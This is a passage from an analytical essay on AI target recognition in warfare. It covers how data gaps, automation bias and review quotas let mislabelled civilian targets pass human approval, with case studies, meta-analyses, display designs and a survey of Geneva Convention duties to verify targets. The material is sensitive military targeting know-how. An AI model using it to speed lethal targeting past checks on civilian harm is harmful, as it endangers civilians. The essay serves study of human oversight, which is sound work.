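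Without the cargo list, it is impossible to say whether the chatbot lacked data. The list may have used an ambiguous technical term, or the intercepts may have been incomplete. The chatbot may also have had everything it needed and invented the connection, in which case missing data did not cause the error. The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Feng attributes it to the chatbot. Both could be right, since the analyst accepted what the chatbot wrote.

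The people who received the report saw what looked like an ordinary intelligence product, and it is unclear from public accounts whether it disclosed the use of AI. If it did not, they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format, not knowingly deferring to a machine. The analyst is more likely to have shown automation bias, provided that the cargo list or another source the analyst could have checked contradicted the chatbot.

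This was also a decision to board a ship rather than fire on one, and the reviewers who stopped it had time to go back to the material behind the report. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and no such material to check.

### Which steps each case supports

The table compares the cases with the four steps of the argument about missing data. No published official finding has confirmed the claims marked "reported" or "alleged".

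| Case | 1. Data fell short | 2. Output did not reveal it | 3. People gave it too much weight | 4. No independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado | Yes | Yes | Partly, through training and rules | Largely, in the minute available |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since the director did not mean to fire | Disputed |
| USS Vincennes | No | No, though the display was hard to read | No | No, the right data were on board |
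| Petrov | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, since radar could confirm only later |
| Lavender | Alleged | Unclear, since users reportedly knew the error rate | Alleged | Disputed |
| Minab | Reported, with support from satellite images | Reported | Reported | No, images and a note existed |
| Chinese ship | Unknown | Reported | Reported, until the review | No, a review found the error |

The Tornado case comes closest to supporting all four steps, and it involved no modern AI. The Vincennes and Petrov cases count against the claim that people always defer to machines. In Minab, evidence that could have corrected the record had existed for years, but the people who approved the target did not have it in front of them. The fourth step should therefore say that the operator cannot reach an independent check before the attack or has no reason to use it, rather than that no such check exists.

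## Whether human approval catches errors caused by missing data

An operator who approves targets is a second check on the machine, and the check is worth most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose a system is wrong on 50 of 1,000 targets. If the operator catches 80% of those errors, 10 get through. If the operator sees only the same deficient data and catches 30%, 35 get through. (These numbers are invented.)

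### How shared errors weaken a second check

An operator can produce either result with the same level of skill. Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles pass along a road, 200 of them covered by tarpaulins. The software mistakes some of the covered vehicles for military ones and makes no other errors. The table also shows how many vehicles the operator would mistake for military ones without the software.

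| | Uncovered | Covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Software's mistakes | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Operator's mistakes when working alone | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Vehicles that both mistake | 0 | 35 | 35 |

All 50 of the software's errors involve covered vehicles, and the operator is wrong about 70% of those. A commander might wrongly expect the operator to catch 80% of the errors, because the operator is right about 80% of all the vehicles.

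Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the general formula for people reading breast X-rays that software has marked:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person. On the road, the product of the two error rates is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 10 vehicles in 1,000, and the covariance adds 0.025, or 25 vehicles. If the operator were especially good at identifying covered vehicles, the covariance would be negative and the operator would miss fewer than 10 of the machine's errors.

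This formula assumes that the software's output does not influence the person. Strigini and colleagues doubted that, so they also modelled a reader who sees the X-ray and the marks together:

P(wrong) = P(wrong | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(wrong | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, and the operator makes a mistake in 70% of those cases and in 1% of the rest. The operator's overall error rate is then 0.035 + 0.0095, or about 45 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Researchers have to watch people use the machine on cases where it fails to measure the 70%, because testing the operator without the machine would not reveal it.

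A person's estimate can be less accurate when a machine agrees with them than when they have no machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models correlation neglect, in which someone treats two overlapping sources as independent. Suppose an operator estimates how many people are in a building from a prior expectation, a look at the video and the software's estimate, all equally precise. If the prior alone has an expected squared error of 1, adding the video lowers it to 1/2, and adding an independent software estimate lowers it to 1/3. But if the software's estimate repeats the error in the operator's own reading of the video, and the operator counts it as confirmation, the paper's formula gives an error of 5/9, which is higher than the 1/2 without the software.

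### What else operators can consult

Independent information for checking a target label can come from a second sensor at another angle, intercepted messages, older images, soldiers near the target or people who know the area. Armed forces collect much of this information to find the enemy. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023), a report by CNA, an American organisation that analyses military operations, calls the civilian environment a "blind spot" for targeting. Information about civilian populations and buildings is often inaccurate or incomplete, and most of the incidents of civilian harm that CNA analysed involved such gaps. An operator who doubts the label "military truck" may therefore find many reports about enemy trucks and none about local farms.

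Good information can also fail to reach the person who decides. CNA (2018) describes an American attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. A drone crew watched three vehicles for about three and a half hours. Image analysts at another site saw the same video, described it in less threatening terms and reported that children were present. The analysts had no direct link to the troops on the ground, who heard only the drone crew's account and never learned about the children. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots' closer view gave them an independent check, but only after they had fired the first missiles. They stopped when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear.

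Software sometimes detects potential targets in places that people are not watching. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, most American surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026). Two of the three farm labourers in the vehicle died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim, and Shabibi does not say what other evidence the commander had.

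### The number of targets and the time for each

According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says that Maven supported almost all the strikes. If an independent check of one target took half an hour, checking 340 targets would take 170 hours, the work of 21 or 22 people on eight-hour shifts. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have required about 63 people.

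A large military could find that many analysts, so the volume of targets makes checking them all impossible only when there are too few staff. By the time of the war, only one person remained on Central Command's civilian-protection team. At this rate, one person could check 16 targets a day, less than 5% of the total.

Extra staff do not help when there is too little time to check each target. If a vehicle will reach a village in two minutes, a half-hour check is useless however many analysts are free. In those two minutes, the operator can use only information that somebody has already gathered or that another sensor is collecting. The operator has far more time to check a building that has stood for years, unless commanders set a short deadline.

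### People also misidentify targets without a machine

Defenders of these systems can still object that soldiers make terrible mistakes unaided. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of all civilian casualties from American operations in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw four people moving rocks on a ridge, one with what looked like a weapon slung over the back. The group had been cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one girl and wounded four others, aged 6 to 17.

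Several human observers can also share one mistake. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He opposes letting machines decide, but thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Modelling in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) supports this idea. When people's judgements are closely correlated, a decision scheme that includes a machine can beat a majority vote of people, even if the machine is less accurate than they are.

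Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, suggest that software could catch other errors. It could warn that the vehicle on screen is no longer the one the crew was following, or that people have walked into the target area while everyone was watching the target.

In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) also argues that philosophers apply a double standard. They welcome self-driving cars because human error causes over 90% of traffic accidents, yet condemn autonomous weapons for weaknesses that the cars share. He concedes that whether either machine reduces harm is an empirical question. His comparison relies on the claim that everyone in a war wants combatants to be clearly distinguishable from civilians, which is often false. CNA reports that many fighters in Afghanistan and Iraq wore no uniforms, and that Iraqi forces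 misused the Red Crescent symbol.

The fair comparison is between error rates with and without the machine, as the objection holds, but the battlefield figures do not provide those rates. The figure of half of all civilian casualties is a share of the harm, so it doesn't show how often soldiers misidentify people. CNA also reports that friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but its examples of friendly fire from that campaign include a Patriot shootdown, where human judgement was hardly unaided. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after it arrived there in December 2017, but the military has not disclosed which strikes used the software, so this finding doesn't establish the two error rates either.

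Experiments outside war allow a cleaner comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the second figure. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

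The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in October. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, which means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without it. But only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of 0.35. The results varied widely between experiments. The analysis also excluded simple classifiers, so the 2024 figures are probably more relevant to target recognition.

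Both meta-analyses favour the objection as it applies to average performance, but neither measures how well people correct the machine's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 416 people and 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three answered by vote, either unaided or with one of two kinds of help from a model. In the first, the model offered three possible answers with reasons. In the second, it split the task into parts and filled in most of them.

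| | Unaided | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers: right when the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts: right when the model was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On questions the model got right, help raised the groups' accuracy by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second, so the shift isn't visible in the totals. The researchers did not assign the help at random, and judging text differs from judging video. But if operators behaved the same way, they would fail to catch about 32 of the 50 wrong targets on their own and about 40 with the software's help.

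On 12.7% of all the questions, unaided groups of people were right and one of the models was wrong. The groups' errors also overlapped less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other. In medicine, Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the doctors and the AI systems made different kinds of errors. People may add less when the AI's data has gaps. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 study that used examples unlike the AI's training data, and on all three of its tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

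Suppose that unaided operators would misjudge 80 of 1,000 targets and the machine misjudges 50. If operators catch 30% of the machine's errors, 35 get through. That is less than half the unaided number, though most of the reduction comes from the machine rather than from human approval. If a data gap raises the machine's errors to 300 and operators still catch 30%, 210 get through. The machine stops being an improvement at about 114 errors per 1,000, when 80 get through. This assumes that the gap does not also make targets harder for unaided people to judge, as a tarpaulin would.

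A system with a lower error rate can also make more errors in total if it finds many more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The human process would produce 8 wrong targets a year at 80 errors per 1,000, while the AI system would produce about 640 at 35 per 1,000.

### Whether distrust is the greater danger

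Other critics worry that operators will reject sound advice. An operator who overrules a correct "civilian" label, for example, may kill someone who would otherwise have been spared. In the experiments with Israeli personnel, participants were warier of software than of human analysts, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which people discounted AI when it was right. The shortfall of 0.54 when the AI is the better judge measures how much people lose by overruling it or using it badly. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Delay can also be harmful. According to The Washington Institute, an American general credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

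This is a strong case against teaching operators to distrust machines in general, but a weaker answer to the problem of missing data. Engineers know the aircraft, the deck and the catapult in detail, so the launch computer rarely operates in conditions that nobody tested, whereas a target recogniser used in a new country often does.

A distrustful operator also catches few errors unless they can tell which labels are likely to be wrong. Suppose a wary operator refuses 30% of the 1,000 targets without being able to tell good labels from bad. That removes 15 of the 50 errors and leaves 35, as before, but it also rejects 285 of the 950 correct targets. A trusting operator with a second camera could catch more errors and reject fewer correct targets. Evidence of aversion therefore counts against the third step of the argument, that operators give outputs too much weight, but not against the fourth.

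### Orders, quotas and procedures

According to the organisational explanation, the operator's psychology is mostly irrelevant. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that reviewers have little reason to look closely if their superiors count targets delivered and errors carry few consequences. They add that the cases they examined, including the school strike in Iran, were not too urgent for a review, but the organisations had not provided for one.

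A quota can cause a reviewer to miss errors even without automation bias. Suppose a reviewer must process 50 targets in an eight-hour shift, and a glance takes 2 minutes while a proper check takes 30. The reviewer can properly check at most 13 targets and must approve the other 37 after a glance. If proper checks catch every error and glances catch none, even a perfectly rational reviewer who chooses which targets to check at random will catch only about a quarter of the errors on average.

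Former State Department official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory. Former civilian harm adviser Larry Lewis said in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that the military has safeguards, but flaws in them produce the same patterns "again and again".

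The best evidence for this view comes from Afghanistan. After an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, the international force there changed its procedures. Before an operation, planners studied normal civilian life in the area and positioned snipers so that troops would have less need of artillery or bombs. CNA reports that civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own troops. It attributes the decline largely to making decisions in advance instead of under pressure. Training also improved, so the new procedures may not explain the whole decline, but the decline did not depend on finding soldiers who never made errors.

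Still, organisational pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The students who deferred to a robot's random advice had no quota or commander, and neither did the people who corrected fewer of a model's errors once it was helping them. Pressure from above and deference to a machine can also reinforce each other, because a hurried reviewer can use a confident label to justify a quick approval. If orders explain most approvals, human review is even less likely to catch errors caused by missing data, because a person who approves under orders catches fewer errors than one who merely trusts the machine too much. The remedy would also be different, since a better display would do little to help a reviewer with 50 targets to process.

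### When the conclusion holds

To catch an error caused by missing data, an operator must have independent information before the attack, consult it, and read it correctly. If each of these happens 93% of the time, the operator catches about 80% of the errors. If each happens 67% of the time, the operator catches about 30%, so an organisation can do fairly well at all three and still let most of the errors through.

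The conclusion that human approval does not catch these errors is strongest for an operator who watches a single video feed, has a minute or two, and does not know that data is missing. This operator cannot tell a mislabelled farm lorry from a real army truck, whatever their attitude to machines. When staff choose a fixed site days ahead, the conclusion holds only if the organisation fails to give them the evidence or time they need, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab. It does not hold where a second source covers the same target and someone is assigned to compare the two, or where operators know which labels to doubt.

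An operator who misses most errors still helps. In the opening example, all 50 errors would get through if nobody checked, and even a poor check stops 15. The danger is that commanders will expect operators to catch more than that. Kahn warns that having a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. Suppose commanders accept a cheaper system that makes 100 errors in 1,000 because they expect operators to catch 80% of them. If the operators catch 30%, 70 errors get through, compared with 50 from the better system with no one checking.

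## Design and training that keep the operator's judgement independent

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, including eleven studies from health care and five from national security. They conclude that explaining a machine's output is often not enough to prevent automation bias, and that getting people to check the output themselves is more promising.

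A good remedy leads people to reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. If they reject more of both, the remedy may only have replaced over-trust with undue distrust. A remedy for data gaps should also work when the software gives no sign of the gap, because that is when the operator most needs help.

### Confidence figures

Confidence figures are meant to help operators decide where to focus their effort. If the software is right 90% of the time when it shows a high figure and 60% of the time when it shows a low one, operators can reserve their checking for the low ones.

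*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a test of this idea with 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned, correctly, that these labels meant it had a 90% or 60% chance of being right. When the label was "highly" confident, these students accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice, and when it was "somewhat" confident, they rejected more of both. Overall, they were no better at telling good advice from bad than the students who saw no confidence information.

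An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which the same paper describes, had a better result. Pilots used a decision aid for dealing with ice on their aircraft. Those who saw its confidence in each case showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots did well to reject it. The low-confidence advice given to the students was right 60% of the time, so a student who always rejected it would have been right only 40% of the time. Confidence figures therefore seem most useful when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. Even then, many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was correct.

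In both experiments, the stated confidence was a real guide to accuracy. A system with a hidden data gap can still label a farm lorry "military truck, 91%", and that figure would make an operator who responded as the students did more likely to approve the attack. An accurate note saying which tests produced the figure, such as "91%, from tests on uncovered vehicles", would be more useful, but only if someone had recorded what the tests covered.

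A general warning probably adds little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a language model's help. The researchers tried showing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that only implied the answer. The experiment showed that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

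### Showing the data behind an answer

A display can also list the sensors and records behind an answer, the age of the data, and what is missing. This can expose a gap that the software has not detected. For example, the date of a satellite image can show the operator that the image is old, even if the software has no record that the building in it has since become a school.

The experiment with uncrewed vehicles included a similar measure. In half the missions, the display included a chart of how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions the score covered. If the program had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart, so a student who compared the two could see what was missing. With the chart, students chose more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. Their accuracy improved because they accepted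 more of the correct advice, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

The paper also cites an experiment by Gegoff and others in which a similar display did help people reject wrong advice, but only in sessions when they had been told the program was less reliable. Operators may therefore overlook a list of sources unless they have a reason to read it. A display could give them that reason by marking the problem, for instance with "image 13 years old" next to the target's name.

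Splitting a system's advice by type of data may not by itself help operators judge whether the advice is correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that compared combined advice with separate advice for each type of data. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong advice.

Explaining why the software gave an answer has had mixed results. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 92 radiologists in which heat maps showed the parts of a breast X-ray that had influenced the AI. The heat maps improved accuracy when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they tended to increase over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. In a study of personnel selection with 1,403 participants, explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong advice.

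Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Romeo and Conti note that the task was solving mazes. Someone can check a suggested route through a maze by tracing it. A heat map over a lorry's wheels shows which part of the picture influenced the label, but it does not let the operator check what is under the tarpaulin or whether the training pictures included covered lorries.

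Showing the operator similar examples may be more useful. If the display showed the training pictures that most resembled the lorry, and all were of uncovered army trucks, the operator might notice the difference even though the software had not flagged it. Romeo and Conti describe research with 16 orthopaedists in which showing similar past cases instead of an AI verdict encouraged doctors to reflect. More reflection does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, however, and doctors examining an X-ray usually have more time than a drone operator.

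### Letting the system decline to answer

If software withholds doubtful answers, nobody can be misled by them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and an AI gave a separate prediction for each condition.

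When the AI's predictions were wrong, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without seeing them and 50% of the time when they saw them. For another group, the system hid the wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". This recovered some of the lost accuracy. But these clinicians left conditions untreated more often than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not.

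The effect of a similar shift in a weapon system would depend on what the software was meant to detect. If it gave no answer on whether a vehicle was military, operators might miss more threats, but they would attack fewer civilians by mistake. If it gave no answer on whether people were near the target, operators might overlook civilians.

The experiment tested this remedy under nearly ideal conditions, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A weapon's software has no correct answers to check its predictions against. If it withholds only its low-confidence answers, it will still show its label for the farm lorry, which has a confidence of 91%.

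A system that sometimes declines to answer may also make its remaining answers more persuasive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it at random. The advice was equally good in both cases. People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes withheld it, while others tended to accept less. Accepting more seems to have helped the experts, because the advice was good. But a trained operator who has watched the software decline to label five vehicles may find its label for the sixth more convincing, even if the software has mislabelled the farm lorry.

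When the software is unsure, showing the operator its best guesses may not help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people more accurate on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong. The researchers did not find this pattern when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

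### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another approach is to have the operator identify the vehicle before the label appears. Psychologists call a step that interrupts automatic acceptance a cognitive forcing function. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

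Buçinca and others tested three such forcing steps with 199 people who were choosing substitute ingredients for meals. In one, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's. Romeo and Conti report that the forcing steps reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations or uncertainty information did. In another study they reviewed, people assessing a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own.

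Other results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which radiologists and cardiologists were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's answer first, although its wrong answers then influenced them more. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer when the AI disagreed, or came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

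A first judgement also gives little protection to someone who is unsure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with visual puzzles. When the AI disagreed with the participants, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time if they had been most confident. The people given random advice by a robot had also answered first, yet they reversed most of their contested answers to match it. The West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues answered first too and seldom switched to wrong advice, but they could check the aircraft against a guide. An operator looking at a tarpaulin in a grainy video is more like the people advised by the robot.

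How disagreements are handled therefore matters as much as the operator's first judgement. In the earlier example of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the software misclassified 50 covered vehicles as military, and an operator working alone would have recognised 15 of those as civilian. If the operator judges first but then gives way in 58% of disagreements, as the students with the robot did, only about six of the 15 escape attack. If every disagreement blocks the attack until someone has obtained more evidence, all 15 could escape. This rule works even when nobody knows about the data gap, because it does not rely on the software to detect the gap. But it does not protect the other 35 vehicles, which the operator would also have mistaken for military ones.

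### Training and accountability

Operators can learn about a machine's failures by experiencing them in training. In a study of 116 people that Romeo and Conti describe, those who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but underestimated the system. Romeo and Conti therefore favour training that shows both. In Monfort and colleagues' experiment, the people who found unmarked tanks had likewise practised with software that missed most tanks.

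Such training prepares operators best for the kinds of failure it includes. Someone who has seen the software confuse vehicles at steep angles will watch for steep angles, but may not think about tarpaulins. The lessons can also go out of date. Puscas notes that operators need additional training when systems continue to learn during use, so that they still understand accurately how the systems work.

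Skill at the task may give broader protection. In a study of 27 radiologists, wrong AI suggestions lowered accuracy from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced, and from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians, those trained in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice about wounds. These results suggest teaching drone operators what local farm vehicles look like, how people load them and when the harvest takes place. Because that knowledge does not come from the software's data, it could expose a gap that testing missed.

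Experience helped less when the software missed something. The radiologists made similar numbers of omission errors whatever their experience, and in a separate set of experiments, people had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than its false alarms. Trainers would therefore need to include exercises in which the screen shows no detections even though a tank or a group of civilians is in view.

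Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy for automation bias. In a study of 93 people selecting job candidates, those who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect. The 1998 experiment with pilots had a similar result.

In those experiments, people were told that they were responsible for their decisions or performance. A commander could instead hold operators accountable for particular steps, such as opening a second image and recording what it shows. This might work better because operators would know exactly what to do, but the review describes no experiment that tested it. Operators could also complete the steps without really checking, especially if they have more targets than they have time to check. Approving and refusing should require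 the same paperwork, so that neither is easier.

### A second source or a second person

Most of these remedies help people use the evidence they already have. The clinicians had a full patient record, and the students had all the information they needed to choose a vehicle. A drone operator who cannot identify a vehicle from the video needs other evidence.

A second person watching the same video may add little. In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, 35 errors remain after the first operator has judged independently. A second operator who also mistakes 70% of covered civilian vehicles for military ones would reduce these to 24 or 25 if the two operators' mistakes on these vehicles were unrelated, but would catch none if the same tarpaulins misled them both. A roadside camera that reveals 90% of the loads would leave three or four errors.

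Pairing people does not guarantee independence, since students in Skitka's study made as many errors in pairs as alone. The second person should at least make their own judgement before seeing the software's label or hearing the first person's opinion, because otherwise the same label can influence both.

Consulting an extra source does not always take much time. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* found that a rifle-mounted device for telling friend from enemy caused no practical increase in reaction time. But independent evidence is useful only if it can distinguish the two things that the operator might confuse. Such devices usually depend on a coded reply, as in the Patriot cases, and neither a farm lorry nor an enemy truck would send one.

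A second source of information is the best remedy for a gap in the data that nobody knows about, because it can be right where the software and the operator are both wrong. It also often takes the most time or resources, since it may require another drone, another analyst or a delay.

### Workload and the rejection of good advice

Checking takes attention that the operator may need elsewhere. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do several simulated tasks at once, with software that could take over some of the work. The aviators had a higher workload and understood the situation less well when displays explained what the automation was doing and why. The students choosing uncrewed vehicles had the opposite experience, perhaps because they had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision. The aviators' software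 took over tasks and did not identify targets, but a drone operator who also has to fly, navigate and answer the radio is in a position more like theirs than the students'.

Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such detail selectively or on request. This would reduce workload but could hide a data gap from an operator who did not think to ask. A compromise would be to hide most of the detail but always show a mismatch, such as an old image or an untested camera angle. Another option is to refer fewer decisions to a busy operator. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) studies software that takes workload into account when selecting objects for a person to classify as "hostile" or "non-hostile".

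People also tend to dislike the measures that work. In the experiment on ingredients, participants preferred simple explanations to the forcing steps, which they found more demanding, even though the forcing steps led to better decisions when the AI was wrong. Asking operators which display they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one. Operators may also rush through a step they find annoying or look for a way round it.

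Romeo and Conti describe a study of 40 people in which the AI had more influence when people had less time for the final decision, and people trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look at the problem beforehand. An operator with only 30 seconds may therefore do better to use more of them before the label appears than after.

Finally, a remedy for automation bias can make operators reject good advice. The experiment with 400 people found that obstacles to accepting advice can make people rely on it less overall without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In a targeting system, operators would then reject some correct "civilian" labels. Tests of a new display should therefore count how many right and wrong labels of each kind operators accept. If a test counted only the wrong "military" labels they rejected, an operator who rejected every label would get a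 perfect score.

### One display with and without these measures

The example of the farm lorry under a tarpaulin shows how the measures could be combined. The lorry is two minutes from a village, the software labels it "military truck, 91%", and the drone waits for approval before it attacks. The second display is an illustration, and none of the experiments above tested the measures in this combination.

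| | Ordinary display | Display with the measures |
|---|---|---|
| First view | Box labelled "military truck, 91%" | Plain outlines around all detected objects, including doubtful ones |
| Operator's first step | Approve or reject | Choose "military", "civilian" or "cannot tell" |
| Confidence | 91% | "91%, from tests on uncovered vehicles only" |
| Sources | Not shown | "One video, from above. No second source." |
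| Similar training pictures | Not shown | Four uncovered army trucks |
| If the operator's answer and the label differ | Not applicable | No attack without a second source |

With the ordinary display, the operator reads the label, sees a truck-shaped object that fits it, and approves the attack within ten seconds.

With the other display, the operator first looks at the unlabelled video for 15 seconds and chooses "cannot tell", because the tarpaulin hides the load. The label then appears with the note about testing. Since the operator's answer and the label differ, the system will not accept an approval yet. The operator spends 45 seconds bringing the drone round for a lower view, sees hay sticking out at the back, and rejects the target. This takes a little over a minute. If the truck had been military, it would have got closer to the village in that time, and an attack might then have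 endangered more people or come too late.

If nobody had recorded that the tests left out covered vehicles, the display would show only "91%", without the note. The other two measures do not require anyone to know about the gap. The operator would still have chosen "cannot tell" before seeing the label, and the four pictures of uncovered trucks might still raise doubts.

These measures would fail with a different vehicle. Suppose a farmer drives an old army truck without a tarpaulin. Every truck of that model in the training pictures was military. The operator chooses "military", the software agrees, and the similar pictures show the same model. Nothing on the display suggests a problem, and the agreement makes the operator more confident. Requiring a second source for every target might catch the mistake if, for example, earlier footage showed the truck leaving a farm. But it would also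 delay the attack on every truck that really is military.

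## What law and military policy require

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to check what they are about to attack, whether or not a machine is helping them, but no treaty requires a display like the second one in that comparison. The main source of this duty to check is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding customary law.

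### Verification, precautions and doubt

Under Article 57 of the protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. For the farm lorry, verification could mean flying the drone round for a lower view. Precautions could be using a smaller warhead or attacking before the lorry reaches the village.

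Many states interpret "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. On this reading, the law requires less of a drone operator with one camera and two minutes than of staff who choose a building weeks ahead. But what an operator can do in two minutes also depends on earlier decisions. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal. It wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. By that standard, commanders who could easily have supplied a second source cannot excuse a mistaken attack by saying that the operator had only one.

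If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat the person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 50 applies to the man with the hoe, and Article 52 applies to a school such as the one in Minab. Lorries are less clear, because armies and farmers both use them.

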